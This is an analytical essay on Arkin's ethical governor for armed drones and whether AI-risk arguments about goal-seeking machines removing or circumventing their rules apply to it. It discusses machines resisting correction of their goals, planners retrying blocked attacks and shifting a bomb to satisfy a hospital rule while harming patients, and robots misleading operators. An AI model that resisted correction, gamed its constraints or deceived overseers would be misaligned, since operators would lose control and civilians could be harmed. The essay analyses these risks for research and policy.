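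The contents of the original utility function resolve the apparent conflict. In the worked example, the first machine's function contains only mission points. A realistic agent with that function would disable the rules to serve its unchanged goal, because 9 is more than 7. The theorem guarantees good behavior only as the utility function measures it, and Everitt and colleagues assume that this function captures what people want.

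For such a machine, a rule that blocks its commands on their way to the weapon is part of the surroundings, like a locked door, rather than part of its utility function or policy, so the theorem does not cover tampering with the rule. Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the state of the game.

The machine that scores forbidden missions at −20 behaves differently. If it changed that score to 10, it would then carry out the forbidden missions, and its average under the current scoring would fall from 7 to about 0. It therefore keeps the −20 for the same reason that the other machine keeps its goal of earning points. The objection applies to rules that are not part of the goal.

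Omohundro expects a machine to protect its goals from change except in three cases, two of which he considers unlikely or obscure. A machine might change its utility function if the function referred to its own stored contents, or it might delete parts of the function it never expected to use in order to save memory. In the third, more realistic case, a machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let others know, in order to deter attacks.

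This suggests putting the ethical rules into the goal. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already argued that a self-modifying AI needs safeguards that it would restore if someone deleted them. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that putting rules inside the goal would work much better than leaving them outside, because even a rule like "do not harm humans" is hard to specify. The machine would no longer have a reason to delete the rule, but if the designers defined harm as pain in the nervous system, for example, a powerful machine could satisfy the rule in ways nobody wanted.

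The machine would also resist corrections. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will oppose its designers' attempts to fix a utility function they specified wrongly. Suppose the designers penalize attacks on hospitals but forget schools. When they try to add schools, the machine judges both versions by its present goal, under which attacks on schools can still earn points, so it has a reason to prevent the change. If the list of protected buildings were outside the goal, and the machine could not change it, a programmer could just add schools.

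## What AI risk researchers and Arkin's defenders said

No AI risk researcher seems to have raised the self-modification objection against Arkin by name. Muehlhauser and Helm raise it against rule-abiding machines in general. Their two examples of proponents are the philosopher Thomas Powers, who wanted a machine that follows Kant's ethics, and the economist Robin Hanson, who wants future robots to obey the law. Their paper does not cite Arkin. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox argue at length against restraining advanced AI with rules. They cite Sparrow and Noel Sharkey, another well-known critic of armed robots, but not Arkin.

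These critics did not examine Arkin's design, so applying the objection to the ethical governor extends their argument. The extension is natural because Muehlhauser and Helm criticize rules that designers add "outside of" a machine's goals, and the governor is a set of rules outside the controller that proposes attacks. Arkin had no published criticism of this kind to answer.

Critics who did name Arkin had other complaints. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the governor as an example and raises the question of how to ensure that it classifies people correctly in wars where fighters wear no uniform. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) cites both Arkin's 2009 book and a chapter by Yudkowsky, but it is about the limits of logic.

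*Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticizes the governor for not learning, which is nearly the opposite of the self-modification objection. The paper says this makes the governor completely dependent on people to adjust it, and also objects that it does not consult other machines. The prototype had no way to weaken its own rules, but continuous learning would give it one.

### The 2008 conference in Memphis

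Arkin and Omohundro both presented their work in March 2008 at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. dblp's *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008) lists both papers in the proceedings. Arkin's formal description of his architecture is on pages 51 to 62, and the Omohundro paper that Muehlhauser and Helm later cited for their claim about removing rules is on pages 483 to 492.

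Arkin and Omohundro spoke in different parts of the AGI-08 program. AGI Conference's schedule, *AGI-08 Conference*, lists Arkin in a session on the architecture of AGI systems. AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Workshop Papers & Videos* lists Omohundro in a workshop that also included J. Storrs Hall's "Engineering Utopia" and a talk on how AGI systems might develop ethically. Omohundro spoke on March 3, the last day. Arkin may have heard him, but no published exchange between them seems to have followed.

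### The limits the critics set on their objection

In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) describe machine ethics as designing for agents that fall between the AI of 2009 and humans in ability, are developed gradually, and operate within a human society. They accept that these assumptions fit the near future well and make the design problem much simpler. They are concerned with machines at or above human-level ability, for which the assumptions may fail.

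By this standard, Arkin's drone is a near-term machine. Gradual development might still fail in a war, regardless of how intelligent the machine is, because a losing army may deploy a new weapon before anyone has tested it properly.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a similar division in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discussing the near-term ethics of AI in one section and the safety of AI that approaches human intelligence in another.

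Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate their argument with a "Golem Genie" that will take any moral theory it is given and enforce it throughout the universe. The genie is dangerous because it has enormous power and takes its instructions literally. Arkin's governor is just as literal but has very little power. A badly written rule could lead the governor to permit an attack that kills people, but the governor cannot reshape the world to satisfy the rule.

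Some of Muehlhauser and Helm's objections to rules would apply even to a weak machine. Rules can conflict, and a rule against harming people may be impossible to obey if every option, including doing nothing, harms someone. Arkin's prohibitions avoid this problem because they cover only the use of weapons, so a robot that holds fire never breaks one. But the robot may then hold fire while someone else kills people it could have protected.

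*Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), a related paper by the same three authors, compares machines that follow an explicit moral theory with human supporters of that theory, and concludes that machine ethics needs moral psychology to succeed fully. The paper is about theories that judge acts by their consequences, but its concern also applies to law. An officer uses a lifetime of unstated knowledge to interpret a ban on attacking cultural property, while the governor has only a list of landmarks.

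Yampolskiy and Fox discuss AI at roughly human level or above, which they thought no AI of their time had reached. They write that simple constraints "have no value" against AIs that are smarter than humans and can get around them. They challenge researchers to find a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. They argue that no rule or constraint could do this, so the machine would have to want to cooperate. Arkin's governor has a much easier task, since it only has to work until people next inspect it.

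Yampolskiy and Fox also disagree with Hanson about machines far more capable than people. In 2009 Hanson argued that people should care more about whether robots obey a shared law than about what the robots want, and he expected this to remain true of such machines. Yampolskiy and Fox accept that law and trade may be enough for AIs of near-human ability, but they argue that a vastly more powerful AI could evade monitoring and resist punishment, and would need nothing people could offer. This reply does not directly affect Arkin's design. Hanson's robots obey the law because it benefits them, while Arkin's governor blocks unlawful attacks regardless of what the robot would gain.

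Yampolskiy and Fox propose that review boards separate narrow AI research from work that might lead to AGI, and restrict only the latter. They call narrow research "certainly ethical" and give mail sorting and spellchecking as examples. Arkin's drone would probably count as narrow, although few people would call research on armed robots certainly ethical. Yampolskiy and Fox were concerned with human extinction and probably did not have weapons in mind.

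Some of their general statements go further. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, the conference paper that he and Fox later expanded, Yampolskiy says that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions are misguided, and he does not limit this claim to highly intelligent machines. The expanded paper adds that no machine should make important moral judgments about people unless we are confident, preferably with mathematical certainty, that we would truly consider those judgments ethical.

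Bombing a convoy with a taxi parked nearby requires such a judgment, so Arkin's robot would fail this test. But it would fail because its team made up the damage figures and the necessity table, and those numbers could be wrong even if the robot never modified itself.

Miles Brundage's *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014) argues that machine ethics may make ethical behavior more likely but cannot guarantee it. Arkin could accept this conclusion, because he promised only that robots would do better than human soldiers.

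### The narrow task Arkin gave the robot

Arkin limited the robot's moral task in two ways. The abstract of his original report, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, describes a system that constrains only lethal actions and takes its limits from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot does not have to decide whether a war is just or work out a moral theory. Arkin calls this limited reasoning "bounded morality," and his main goal was to enforce the laws of war in a form he believed was achievable.

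Unlike the Golem Genie's moral theory, Arkin's prohibitions give the robot no goal, so it could satisfy them all by staying on the ground.

Arkin does not seem to have discussed superintelligence in connection with the governor. He comes closest to the AI risk debate when he lists reasons people kill civilians in war, such as revenge, profit and lust for power. He writes that these ways of thinking are alien to current AI research and will probably remain so.

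That seems right for revenge, but the list also includes "utility", which means killing civilians to help the war effort, and killing people who might later become fighters. A machine without emotions that scored its options only by military advantage could select either kind of killing if no rule excluded it. Omohundro's argument about goal-seeking machines concerns this kind of calculation, which Arkin's list does not separate from human passions.

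Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes behavior similar to what the objection predicts for robots. In the Surgeon General's survey of American troops in Iraq, just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Arkin also cites an account of American commanders in Vietnam who thought the laws of war were unrealistic and made victory less likely.

Arkin sees findings like these as a reason to use robots, since soldiers under pressure could not get a governor to apply its rules more loosely. An AI risk researcher might take them as a warning that anything pursuing a goal will have an incentive to loosen the rules that obstruct it. The two views are compatible if the robot lacks either the motive or the means those units had.

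People interested in AI risk knew about Arkin. In 2013 a member of one of their online forums posted a long extract from his remarks about a proposed ban on autonomous weapons. Arkin said he was not against a ban but preferred a moratorium while researchers investigated whether the weapons could reduce civilian deaths. If they could, he thought there would be a moral imperative to use them. The extract did not discuss self-modification.

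### Howard's defense of Arkin

In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, written during the war in Ukraine, the philosopher Don Howard defends Arkin's main idea, the standard of doing better than the average human soldier. He tells readers not to linger over the architecture, parts of which he considers dated. Arkin would probably not object, since he described the work in his original report as "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, 2008). Howard also uses the name "Ethical Adaptor" for the component that Arkin calls the ethical governor.

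Howard's main example is the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. He argues that a drone built to Arkin's design would not have fired on the hospital, because its orders would typically include the coordinates of hospitals and a large red cross on a roof is easy to recognize. A human could have overridden the drone, but it would have warned that the attack might be a war crime.

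Kunduz is a favorable case for the governor because the rule against attacking hospitals is clear. But Howard's conclusion depends on someone having loaded the right coordinates or the robot seeing the hospital's symbol. He also admits that another military could build a robot that fires by default.

Howard concedes that nobody can write a rule for every situation in battle, and that this limits where robots like Arkin's would be suitable. He proposes supplementing the rules with learning, an idea he takes from the book *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. He and others are trying to use neural networks to instill moral habits in machines, roughly as parents do with their children.

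Arkin objects that people cannot see how a neural network reaches a decision. He argues that a robot controlled by one could not justify its choices, an ability he considers a minimum requirement for a moral machine, and that its operator could not reliably predict what it would do. Howard replies that people are also somewhat unpredictable and that their justifications are rationalizations after the fact, so we should not demand more of robots. He adds that researchers are making progress on methods for explaining what neural networks do.

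This reply is a weak defense of Arkin's project. Arkin wants robots to do better than people, so saying that people have the same fault does not help much. A rationalization after the attack also comes too late for the operator who has to accept responsibility before the mission.

Muehlhauser and Helm side with Arkin on this point. They reject machines that learn ethics from examples, because the machine may learn the wrong principle, and they conclude that a machine's goals are safe only if they are designed explicitly. They illustrate the danger with an often-repeated story, possibly a legend, about an army that trained a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest. The network did well on the original set of photographs, including ones it had not seen in training, but failed on a new set. In the original set, the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on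 a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize shadows instead of tanks.

Howard has a better answer to the objection that people disagree about which morality to program. He accepts that health-care robots in Saudi Arabia and Europe might follow different customs about seeing an unveiled patient, but argues that weapons are a more limited case because countries with very different customs have accepted the main principles of the Geneva Conventions. This supports Arkin's decision to code the law instead of a moral theory, although governments that accept the same treaty may disagree about how it applies to a particular attack.

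Instead of a ban, Howard wants to build on Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. He proposes detailed standards and realistic tests that depend on how a military will use the weapon. A missile that searches for tanks in a marked area might only have to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, while a robot guarding a checkpoint would have to distinguish between people. Each state would certify its own weapons, so the conflict of interest that Matthias described would remain.

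Tests of this kind suit Arkin's prototype, whose rules stay the same until people change them. They would suit Howard's own moral learners less well, because a machine that keeps learning may behave differently a month later. Howard mentions that states can already avoid a review by describing a new weapon as a minor modification of an old one. They could describe a software update the same way.

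Howard was probably right that the major powers would not accept a ban soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were still resisting legally binding controls when countries met in Geneva in November 2026 (Foulkes, 2026, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*).

### Recent views of the governor

Engineers still treat Arkin's work as a starting point. Dennis and Fisher write that he and his team generally get credit for the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. *Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, calls his proposal the earliest for a practical ethical governor.

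In 2026, *Mechanical Conscience* counted the governor among the closest predecessors of its design. It also described a newer system, GRACE, that separates reasoning about norms from the pursuit of goals. This separation makes the reasoning easier for people to inspect and challenge. Muehlhauser and Helm expected a superoptimizer to defeat a similar arrangement, in which the rules are outside the goals.

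Fiction has connected the two subjects more directly. The narrator of Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries* is a security robot that has removed its own constraints by hacking its "governor module". Slocombe and Dennis (2021) compare these fictional modules with real research on machine ethics.

Arkin does not seem to have published anything new about the governor in 2025 or 2026. The IEEE Computer Society listed him as a visiting speaker until December 2025, and one of his advertised talks was about robots that need to mislead.

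Sparrow has continued to write and speak about autonomous weapons. Jacobin introduced its September 2026 interview with him, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, by complaining that talk of a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from weapons that already kill people with little human oversight. Arkin's critics and defenders mostly argue about such weapons, while the researchers who developed the self-modification objection were mainly concerned with machines that did not yet exist.

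## Whether Arkin's robot meets the conditions of the objection

Arkin's governor is a set of rules outside the software that proposes attacks, and Muehlhauser and Helm expected a sufficiently capable machine to defeat rules placed there. Whether Arkin's robot could do so depends on the objection's five premises. The published design clearly satisfies one, that the machine does not itself value the rules, and satisfies the premise about goals only loosely. It does not satisfy the other three when the objection is that the robot would remove the rules. Circumventing the rules requires less, and the design is more vulnerable to that.

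### A mission without a payoff

The objection begins with a machine that pursues a goal its rules sometimes obstruct. In everyday language, the drone is such a machine. Its mission is to hunt enemy troops, and in the funeral scenario the governor stopped it from attacking some of them.

But the objection applies only to a machine that compares outcomes and calculates that it would do better without the rules. The drone's behavioral controller only turns stimuli into responses. When the governor blocks an attack, the drone has no score to lower, and it resumes its route. Disabling the rules is worthwhile only if b × V > c, but the controller has no V because it gets no reward from any mission. The army may lose something when the drone holds fire, but the drone does not calculate that loss.

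Arkin's team also left out the goal of survival, which often conflicts with the laws of war. Soldiers who kill civilians commonly plead self-defense. Arkin and colleagues think a robot never needs that excuse, but they concede that nobody can guarantee builders will make it put civilian lives first. An army that has paid millions for a drone might well add a behavior to protect it, and the rules would then conflict with the drone's goals more often.

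The next premise is that the machine does not itself value keeping the rules. This is true of the simulated drone, whose controller the team set to attack every enemy target it identified. Ethical behavioral control, which nobody built, would have narrowed what the controller proposes, but it would not have given the robot a reason to keep its limits.

The weapon search is a partial exception. It selects the release position with the least estimated harm among those the rules allow, so it pursues part of the rules' purpose. This affects circumvention, which depends on whether the machine values a rule's purpose, but not removal.

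### No access to the rules

To remove its rules, the machine must also represent them as something it could change. The robot stores its rules in readable form, and each rule has a field that switches it on or off, but that field is there for people to use. The controller receives objects labelled with classes such as "combatant" and returns responses. The planner works from a mission, a map and reports of blocked attacks. The published design gives neither of them a model of what would happen if someone edited a rule.

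Engineers could test the premise by reading through the robot's stored facts and its planner's model for anything that describes the rule memory or the effect of changing it. Arkin and colleagues suggest that this kind of inspection may be possible in their 2009 paper on responsibility, where they discuss when a soldier at the Nuremberg trials could defend himself by saying he had followed orders. He had to believe that the act was permissible and that it was the only morally reasonable thing to do. They think these conditions would be fairly easy to demonstrate for a robot, because its beliefs "can be well-known and characterized, and perhaps even inspected".

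The team assumed explicit representations and excluded learning robots from this part of the discussion. Those conditions matter here too, because neural networks do not store what they have learned as statements. If the controller were a neural network, an engineer would learn little from searching it for a readable statement about the rules and finding none.

The objection also requires that the machine can change its rules or build a successor without them. The drone can fly, observe, fire or hold fire, and none of these actions writes to the memory that holds its rules. It cannot program or assemble another drone. A software fault could still corrupt the rules, but that would be an accident rather than a means to the robot's goal.

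Arkin and his colleagues considered and rejected a design in which the robot suspends its own rules. Perri 6, a British social scientist, had assumed in 2001 that programmers would give armed machines rules of engagement and expect the machines to set them aside only in certain emergencies. Arkin's team replied that they did not trust this idea because it leaves open who is responsible when a machine sets its rules aside.

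The last premise is that the machine is capable enough to change its rules before people stop it. The drone cannot do this, however well it flies, because it has no model of its rules and no action that affects them.

### Rules the adaptor adds between missions

The adaptor is the part of the design that comes closest to the removal the objection describes, because its planned after-action reflection would change the robot's own rules. This is literally self-modification, but it differs from the objection's case in the reason for the change and in who makes the final decision.

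The machine in the objection changes its rules because they obstruct its goal, whereas the adaptor would change them because an attack did more harm than the governor forecast. The changes described in 2012 add prohibitions, which leave the robot fewer ways to complete its missions. For example, a drone that bombed a convoy and killed two people in a nearby house might return with a rule against bombing near houses, which a machine whose goal was to destroy more convoys would have no reason to add.

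Arkin and colleagues require that no learned change take effect during a mission, and that the operator receive an explanation of every change before the next mission. The robot therefore cannot loosen a rule during an attack that the rule is blocking. An operator who dislikes a change can at least refuse to send the robot out. As long as people have that power and use it, they keep the final say, and the adaptor is more like a junior officer proposing an amendment to the regulations than a machine rewriting itself.

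However, the supervision has a gap. The same paper says that the developer of any added rule must take responsibility for its wording and ethical appropriateness, but a rule written by the adaptor has no human developer. The person who approves the rule could be held responsible instead, but they would need the time and training to test it, and an operator preparing for a mission may have neither.

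A short program could do part of the checking before each mission. It would compare the old rules with the new ones and reject any update that deletes, narrows or switches off a prohibition. It would also have to reject new obligations, because the robot can fire only if at least one obligation is true, and each new one gives it another occasion to fire. With this check, the adaptor could only make the rules stricter, even if the operator clicked through the explanation without reading it.

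### Whether the robot is safe only because it is weak

Someone who accepts the objection could grant all this and reply that the robot keeps its rules only because it is too weak to do otherwise. This is partly right, but a machine can be weak because it has few actions available or because it chooses badly among them, and these two kinds of weakness have different consequences.

Suppose engineers give the drone sharper sensors, a faster planner and much better predictions of where convoys will go. It would get far better at finding and bombing convoys, but no closer to editing its rules, because none of its actions can change them. Similarly, chess programs that beat every human player still can't change how a bishop moves, because they can only make legal moves. The robot can't remove its rules mainly because its list of actions is short, and this can remain true even if its other abilities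 improve greatly.

The danger is that engineers will add actions to the list for good reasons. A drone that could install its own software updates would be easier to maintain on a long deployment, but it would also have an action that could change the governor's rules. The governor would not block that action, because it checks only lethal responses.

Omohundro also suggested that a machine might trick a human operator into making a change it could not make itself. Arkin's laboratory has worked on robots that deceive, and the 2012 paper by Arkin and colleagues that describes the governor and the adaptor also presents research on when a robot should trust or deceive the humans it deals with. The paper acknowledges the ethical implications of giving machines this ability. The weapon architecture does not use that research. If an army combined the two, the two-key protection on the rules would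 depend on people whom the robot was equipped to mislead.

"Safe only because it is weak" fairly describes the conditions under which the design is safe, but it is a poor reason to reject the design for a machine that meets them. Because safety depends on those conditions, somebody has to review every upgrade for new ways the machine could access its rules, including upgrades that seem unrelated to weapons.

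### Whether an army would field the same machine

A more serious doubt is that the robot an army eventually uses might learn, even if the prototype does not. Arkin and colleagues wrote that they did not advocate subsymbolic learning for the ethical components "currently" and "at this time", which leaves room for them to advocate it later. The restriction also covers only the ethical components, so the robot could still use a neural network to recognize targets or propose attacks.

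The project was also small. According to Arkin's final report, the grant supported three graduate students at half time, an undergraduate at a little over a third of full time, and 10% of Arkin's own time. A team of that size could show that the governor's logic works but could not build and test a weapon. Arkin and colleagues described the research as a proof of concept and said its coded rules might not cover everything a battlefield requires.

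Arkin nevertheless wanted others to take the work further. In the conclusion of his 2007 report, which Schneier on Security reproduces in part, he calls the architecture "the beginnings of an ethical robotic warfighter". He also lists an April 2009 talk to an Army Science Board study on armed ground robots. His talk at a Defense Department workshop in September 2007 was titled "Moving to the Next Level: Experiential and Ethical Reasoning for Autonomous Systems". The word "experiential" suggests he was already thinking about robots that draw on experience as well as rules.

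This counterargument succeeds against anyone who cites the prototype as evidence that fielded robots are safe, but it does not show that the objection applies to fielded robots. A robot with a learned controller could remove its rules only if it could represent them and act on them, and engineers could build it without either ability. But they would have to test the objection's premises again for that robot, and its beliefs would be much harder to inspect.

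The self-modification objection does not apply to the design as Arkin published it. The objection requires a robot that has a model of its rules as changeable and an action that changes them, and Arkin's robot has neither. This conclusion does not depend on trusting the robot's motives, since the simulated controller had no inclination to obey the law.

### Planning again after a block

To circumvent its rules, a robot needs only a way to find actions that they permit, not access to the rules themselves. After an attack is blocked, the planner plans again with a list of the rules that the attack failed to satisfy, which would be very useful to a machine looking for loopholes.

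Much of the replanning this allows would be harmless. Suppose the governor blocks the attack on the soldiers at the funeral because they are near a cemetery. The planner could have the drone circle until the soldiers leave, then attack them on an empty road, where enemy soldiers are ordinarily lawful targets. The new plan obeys the rule and respects its purpose, which is to protect the cemetery.

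Other plans would be worse. The drone could fly low over the cemetery to frighten the soldiers into leaving, and they might run into a street full of houses. The governor would not stop the low pass, because flying low is not a lethal response. The governor would check the attack that followed, but by then the drone would have moved the fighting closer to civilians.

The planner could also defeat the governor through persistence. Suppose the governor wrongly permits 2% of unlawful attacks, and the planner keeps submitting new versions of an attack until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 unlawful versions gets through is

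1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

Over fifty attempts, a check that is wrong one time in fifty would probably fail at least once. These numbers are only illustrative, and real errors would not be independent. If the robot's map leaves out a hospital, the same mistake affects the check on every version of the attack, and if the map is right, the governor may block all fifty. Still, repeated attempts can raise the chance of a wrong approval and cannot lower it.

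In the prototype, a blocked drone resumed its mission, so the team did not demonstrate this kind of search. The design also alerts the operator to the rule involved, and an operator would probably notice fifty alerts about the same convoy. A limit on retries would help more. For example, after two or three blocks on the same target, the robot could drop it until a person had reviewed the reasons. The planner might also work with less information. The operator needs to know exactly which rule blocked an attack, but the planner could often work with only an instruction to leave the target alone.

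### A hospital 600 feet from the bomb

In its one real search for permitted attacks, the prototype looked for a weapon and a release position. The team's invented figures for the GBU-12 bomb show how this search could pick an attack that satisfies the hospital rule without protecting the patients.

The bomb damages buildings within 500 feet of where it lands and can hurt noncombatants within 2,000 feet. The prototype also counts a target as hit if the bomb lands within 1,000 feet of it, though a real 500-pound bomb would have to land much closer. In the team's convoy mission, the search rejected a release position because the hospital was inside the area of structural damage.

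Suppose a hospital stands 300 feet west of an enemy convoy. A bomb dropped directly on the convoy would damage the hospital, so the prohibition is true, and the search discards that position and tries others. If the bomb lands 300 feet east of the convoy, the convoy is still well within 1,000 feet of the impact, but the hospital is 600 feet away. The building escapes damage, so the prohibition is false, even though the patients are well inside the 2,000-foot radius where the bomb can hurt people.

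Moving the bomb farther east does not put the patients outside the casualty radius. The search considers only positions from which the bomb would destroy the convoy, so the bomb can land at most 1,000 feet from the convoy and 1,300 feet from the hospital. On these figures, if a hospital is less than 1,000 feet from the convoy, every position that destroys the convoy leaves the patients within the casualty radius.

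| Hospital's distance from the impact | Does the structural-damage test block the position? | What protects the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 500 ft | Yes | The prohibition |
| 500 to 2,000 ft | No | Only the casualty estimate |
| More than 2,000 ft | No | Their distance from the bomb |

The middle band is large because a circle with a radius of 2,000 feet has 16 times the area of one with a radius of 500 feet. The structural-damage test therefore covers only a sixteenth of the area in which the bomb can hurt civilians.

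In the rest of that area, patients depend on the separate casualty estimate. If it is right, the governor may still protect them. If the hospital holds 200 people and the software rates that many casualties as high collateral damage, the necessity table forbids the bomb for any target rated from 1 to 4. The search would then try a Hellfire missile, which endangers a far smaller area. For a target rated 5, the table permits high damage, so even a perfect estimate would not save the patients.

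Now suppose the estimate is wrong. Perhaps the software relies on an old intelligence report that the staff evacuated the hospital last week, or assumes that anyone inside an undamaged building is safe. The estimate falls to zero, and at zero the table permits an attack on a target of any importance, even one rated 1. The prohibition is false, an obligation to engage convoys is true, and the estimated damage is acceptable, so the governor permits the attack.

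The adaptor would react only after the bomb had landed, and only if the robot or someone on the ground discovered the casualties. It might then protect people near the next convoy.

The badly written rule is part of the problem, but the search makes it worse. A robot that could only aim straight at the convoy would have been blocked by the prohibition and held fire. The search turned a blocked attack into a permitted one by moving the bomb to where the rule allowed it. This fits the definition of circumvention, since the attack obeys the rule as coded but defeats its purpose, which is to protect the sick and wounded as well as the walls around them.

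Arkin's robot meets the conditions only in a weak form, because its search counts noncombatant casualties and tries to reduce them. It harms the hospital's patients only when the casualty estimate is wrong or the target's rating allows the harm. The search also has few options. It can change the weapon and where the drone releases it, but it cannot cut the hospital's electricity or block the road its ambulances use. The superoptimizer that Muehlhauser and Helm describe would have far more options and would give the patients' safety no weight.

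The objection's point about circumvention applies to the published design to a limited extent. The robot cannot change itself, and preventing it from doing so would not have helped the people in the hospital. More weapons and release positions would give the search more ways to satisfy a flawed rule, even if the rest of the robot stayed the same.

### What fixed rules protect

Arkin could answer that fixed rules are an advantage here, because the laws of war are meant to stay the same even when a commander finds them inconvenient. Arkin and colleagues cite Walzer, who describes how those laws can erode slowly when people think their cause is so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less.

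The argument is strong as an answer to removal. A machine that revised its own rules according to results could repeat the slow erosion Walzer describes, with each exception making the next easier to justify. The governor applies the same prohibition on the hundredth day of a war as on the first, unless people change it. Lawyers can read the prohibition before the war starts, and engineers can test it once and know that the robot will have the same rule in battle.

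Fixed rules help much less against circumvention. The prohibition in the example stayed exactly as people wrote it, but the prototype tested only for structural damage. At 500 feet, the bomb passed that test and still reached the patients, so the rule did not protect the hospital as the law requires. A flawed fixed rule will also fail in the same way on every mission until somebody corrects it.

Once somebody noticed the error, a programmer could easily correct it by making the hospital rule use the 2,000-foot casualty radius. This would rule out the GBU-12 against any convoy within 1,000 feet of a hospital. The army would have to give up some targets or attack them with a Hellfire, which would have a much smaller chance of success. The robot would not resist the correction, unlike a machine that protects its own goals. But the governor's log would not reveal the error, because it would show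 an attack that had satisfied every rule.

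## Failures of perception and of the written rules

The governor reasons from statements such as "target is discriminated", and if that statement is false, correct reasoning can permit an unlawful attack. The log would show no violation, just as it shows none when a rule is flawed. Specialists in robotics, law and military ethics mostly raised objections of this kind, which would hold even if no machine ever modified itself.

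Arkin conceded much of this in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, a reply to campaigners for a ban. He lists "profound technological challenges" that remain, including identifying targets reliably on the spot and recognizing people who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender. His team had already admitted that the prototype assumed better discrimination than anyone could achieve in most situations.

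### A recognizer that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a drone watches a town of 2,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. Its recognizer correctly classifies 95% of the combatants and 95% of the civilians. It flags 95 combatants as combatants. It also flags 5% of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people, so half of the people it flags are civilians.

In general, let s be the share of combatants that the recognizer flags, f the share of civilians it flags by mistake, and π the share of combatants in the population. The chance that a flagged person really is a combatant is

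sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

With s = 0.95, f = 0.05 and π = 0.05, this comes to 0.5. A flag is less likely to be correct when combatants are rarer, even if the recognizer's error rates stay the same.

Whether this affects the governor depends on λ, the certainty perception assigns to each classification. If λ is well calibrated, nine out of ten people with a score of 0.9 are combatants. A calibrated recognizer that could not distinguish its correct flags from its mistaken ones would give everyone it flagged in this town a score of 0.5. With the threshold τ at 0.9, the robot would not fire.

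But a score is calibrated only for a particular population. Suppose the engineers tuned the software on a test range with equal numbers of soldiers and civilians:

| | Test range | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Civilians present | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Combatants flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Civilians flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 95% | 50% |
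| Certainty that the software reports | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the range, the score of 0.95 was accurate. In the town the software still reports 0.95, so all 190 people pass the threshold, and the evidence generator posts "target is discriminated" for each of them. The rule check receives only that statement, so it cannot detect that the statement is false half the time.

Better recognition would help, but the improvement would have to be large. For nine out of ten flags in this town to be right, a recognizer that still found 95 combatants could wrongly flag no more than 10 civilians, and would have to classify about 99.5% of the town's civilians correctly.

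An easier remedy follows from Arkin's argument about self-preservation, since a robot that does not need to protect itself can wait and look again. A soldier who thinks someone is about to shoot may not have time to look again. If the errors on the two looks were independent, the recognizer would flag about 90 combatants and 5 civilians both times, so about 95% of the people it flagged twice would be combatants. But real errors are often not independent. A recognizer that mistakes a farmer for a guerrilla because he carries a rifle to guard his goats will make the same mistake on the second look.

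### What the robot would have to recognize

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought the problem extended beyond error rates. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) argues that robots lack adequate sensing, a usable definition of a civilian, and common sense.

He writes that cameras, lasers and infrared detectors may show that something is a human but not much else. Laboratories had software that recognized still faces, but British teenagers were already defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. He also describes the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database of friendly radars and dives on the radar if it finds no match. The Harpy cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a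 school.

Arkin expects sensors to improve, and lists radar that can see through walls, along with acoustic and seismic sensing. That seems a fair reply to the case of the hooded jackets. It is a weaker reply to the case of the Harpy, whose sensor detects the radar as intended but provides no information about the building underneath it.

Sharkey also argues that the written law does not define civilians precisely enough for a programmer, who has to specify every element of a procedure. The 1949 Geneva Conventions rely on common sense to identify civilians, and the 1977 addition defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Arkin's design partly avoids this problem because it holds fire unless it positively identifies a combatant, so it never has to recognize a civilian. This fits the 1977 rule that people count as civilians in case of doubt.

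The next difficulty is deciding who counts as a "combatant". Uniforms settle most cases in a war between armies, but in an insurgency, a civilian may lawfully be targeted only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The robot would therefore have to judge what a person is doing and why.

*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave an example of a failure of perception. A frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand her fear and the children's game, while a robot might register only a person running toward it and two armed individuals. The report listed Arkin's governor among the mechanisms supporters had proposed to keep such weapons lawful, and concluded that even with them the robots would apparently be unable to obey the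 key principles of the laws of war.

In Arkin's governor, the outcome of this scene depends on how perception classifies the children before the governor checks its rules. The rules don't protect them if perception labels them "combatant" with enough certainty, no prohibition applies, and the mission includes an obligation to engage combatants. The children are in much less danger if the software registers its uncertainty, because the robot then waits. In that case it may do better than a nervous soldier who takes the toys for real guns.

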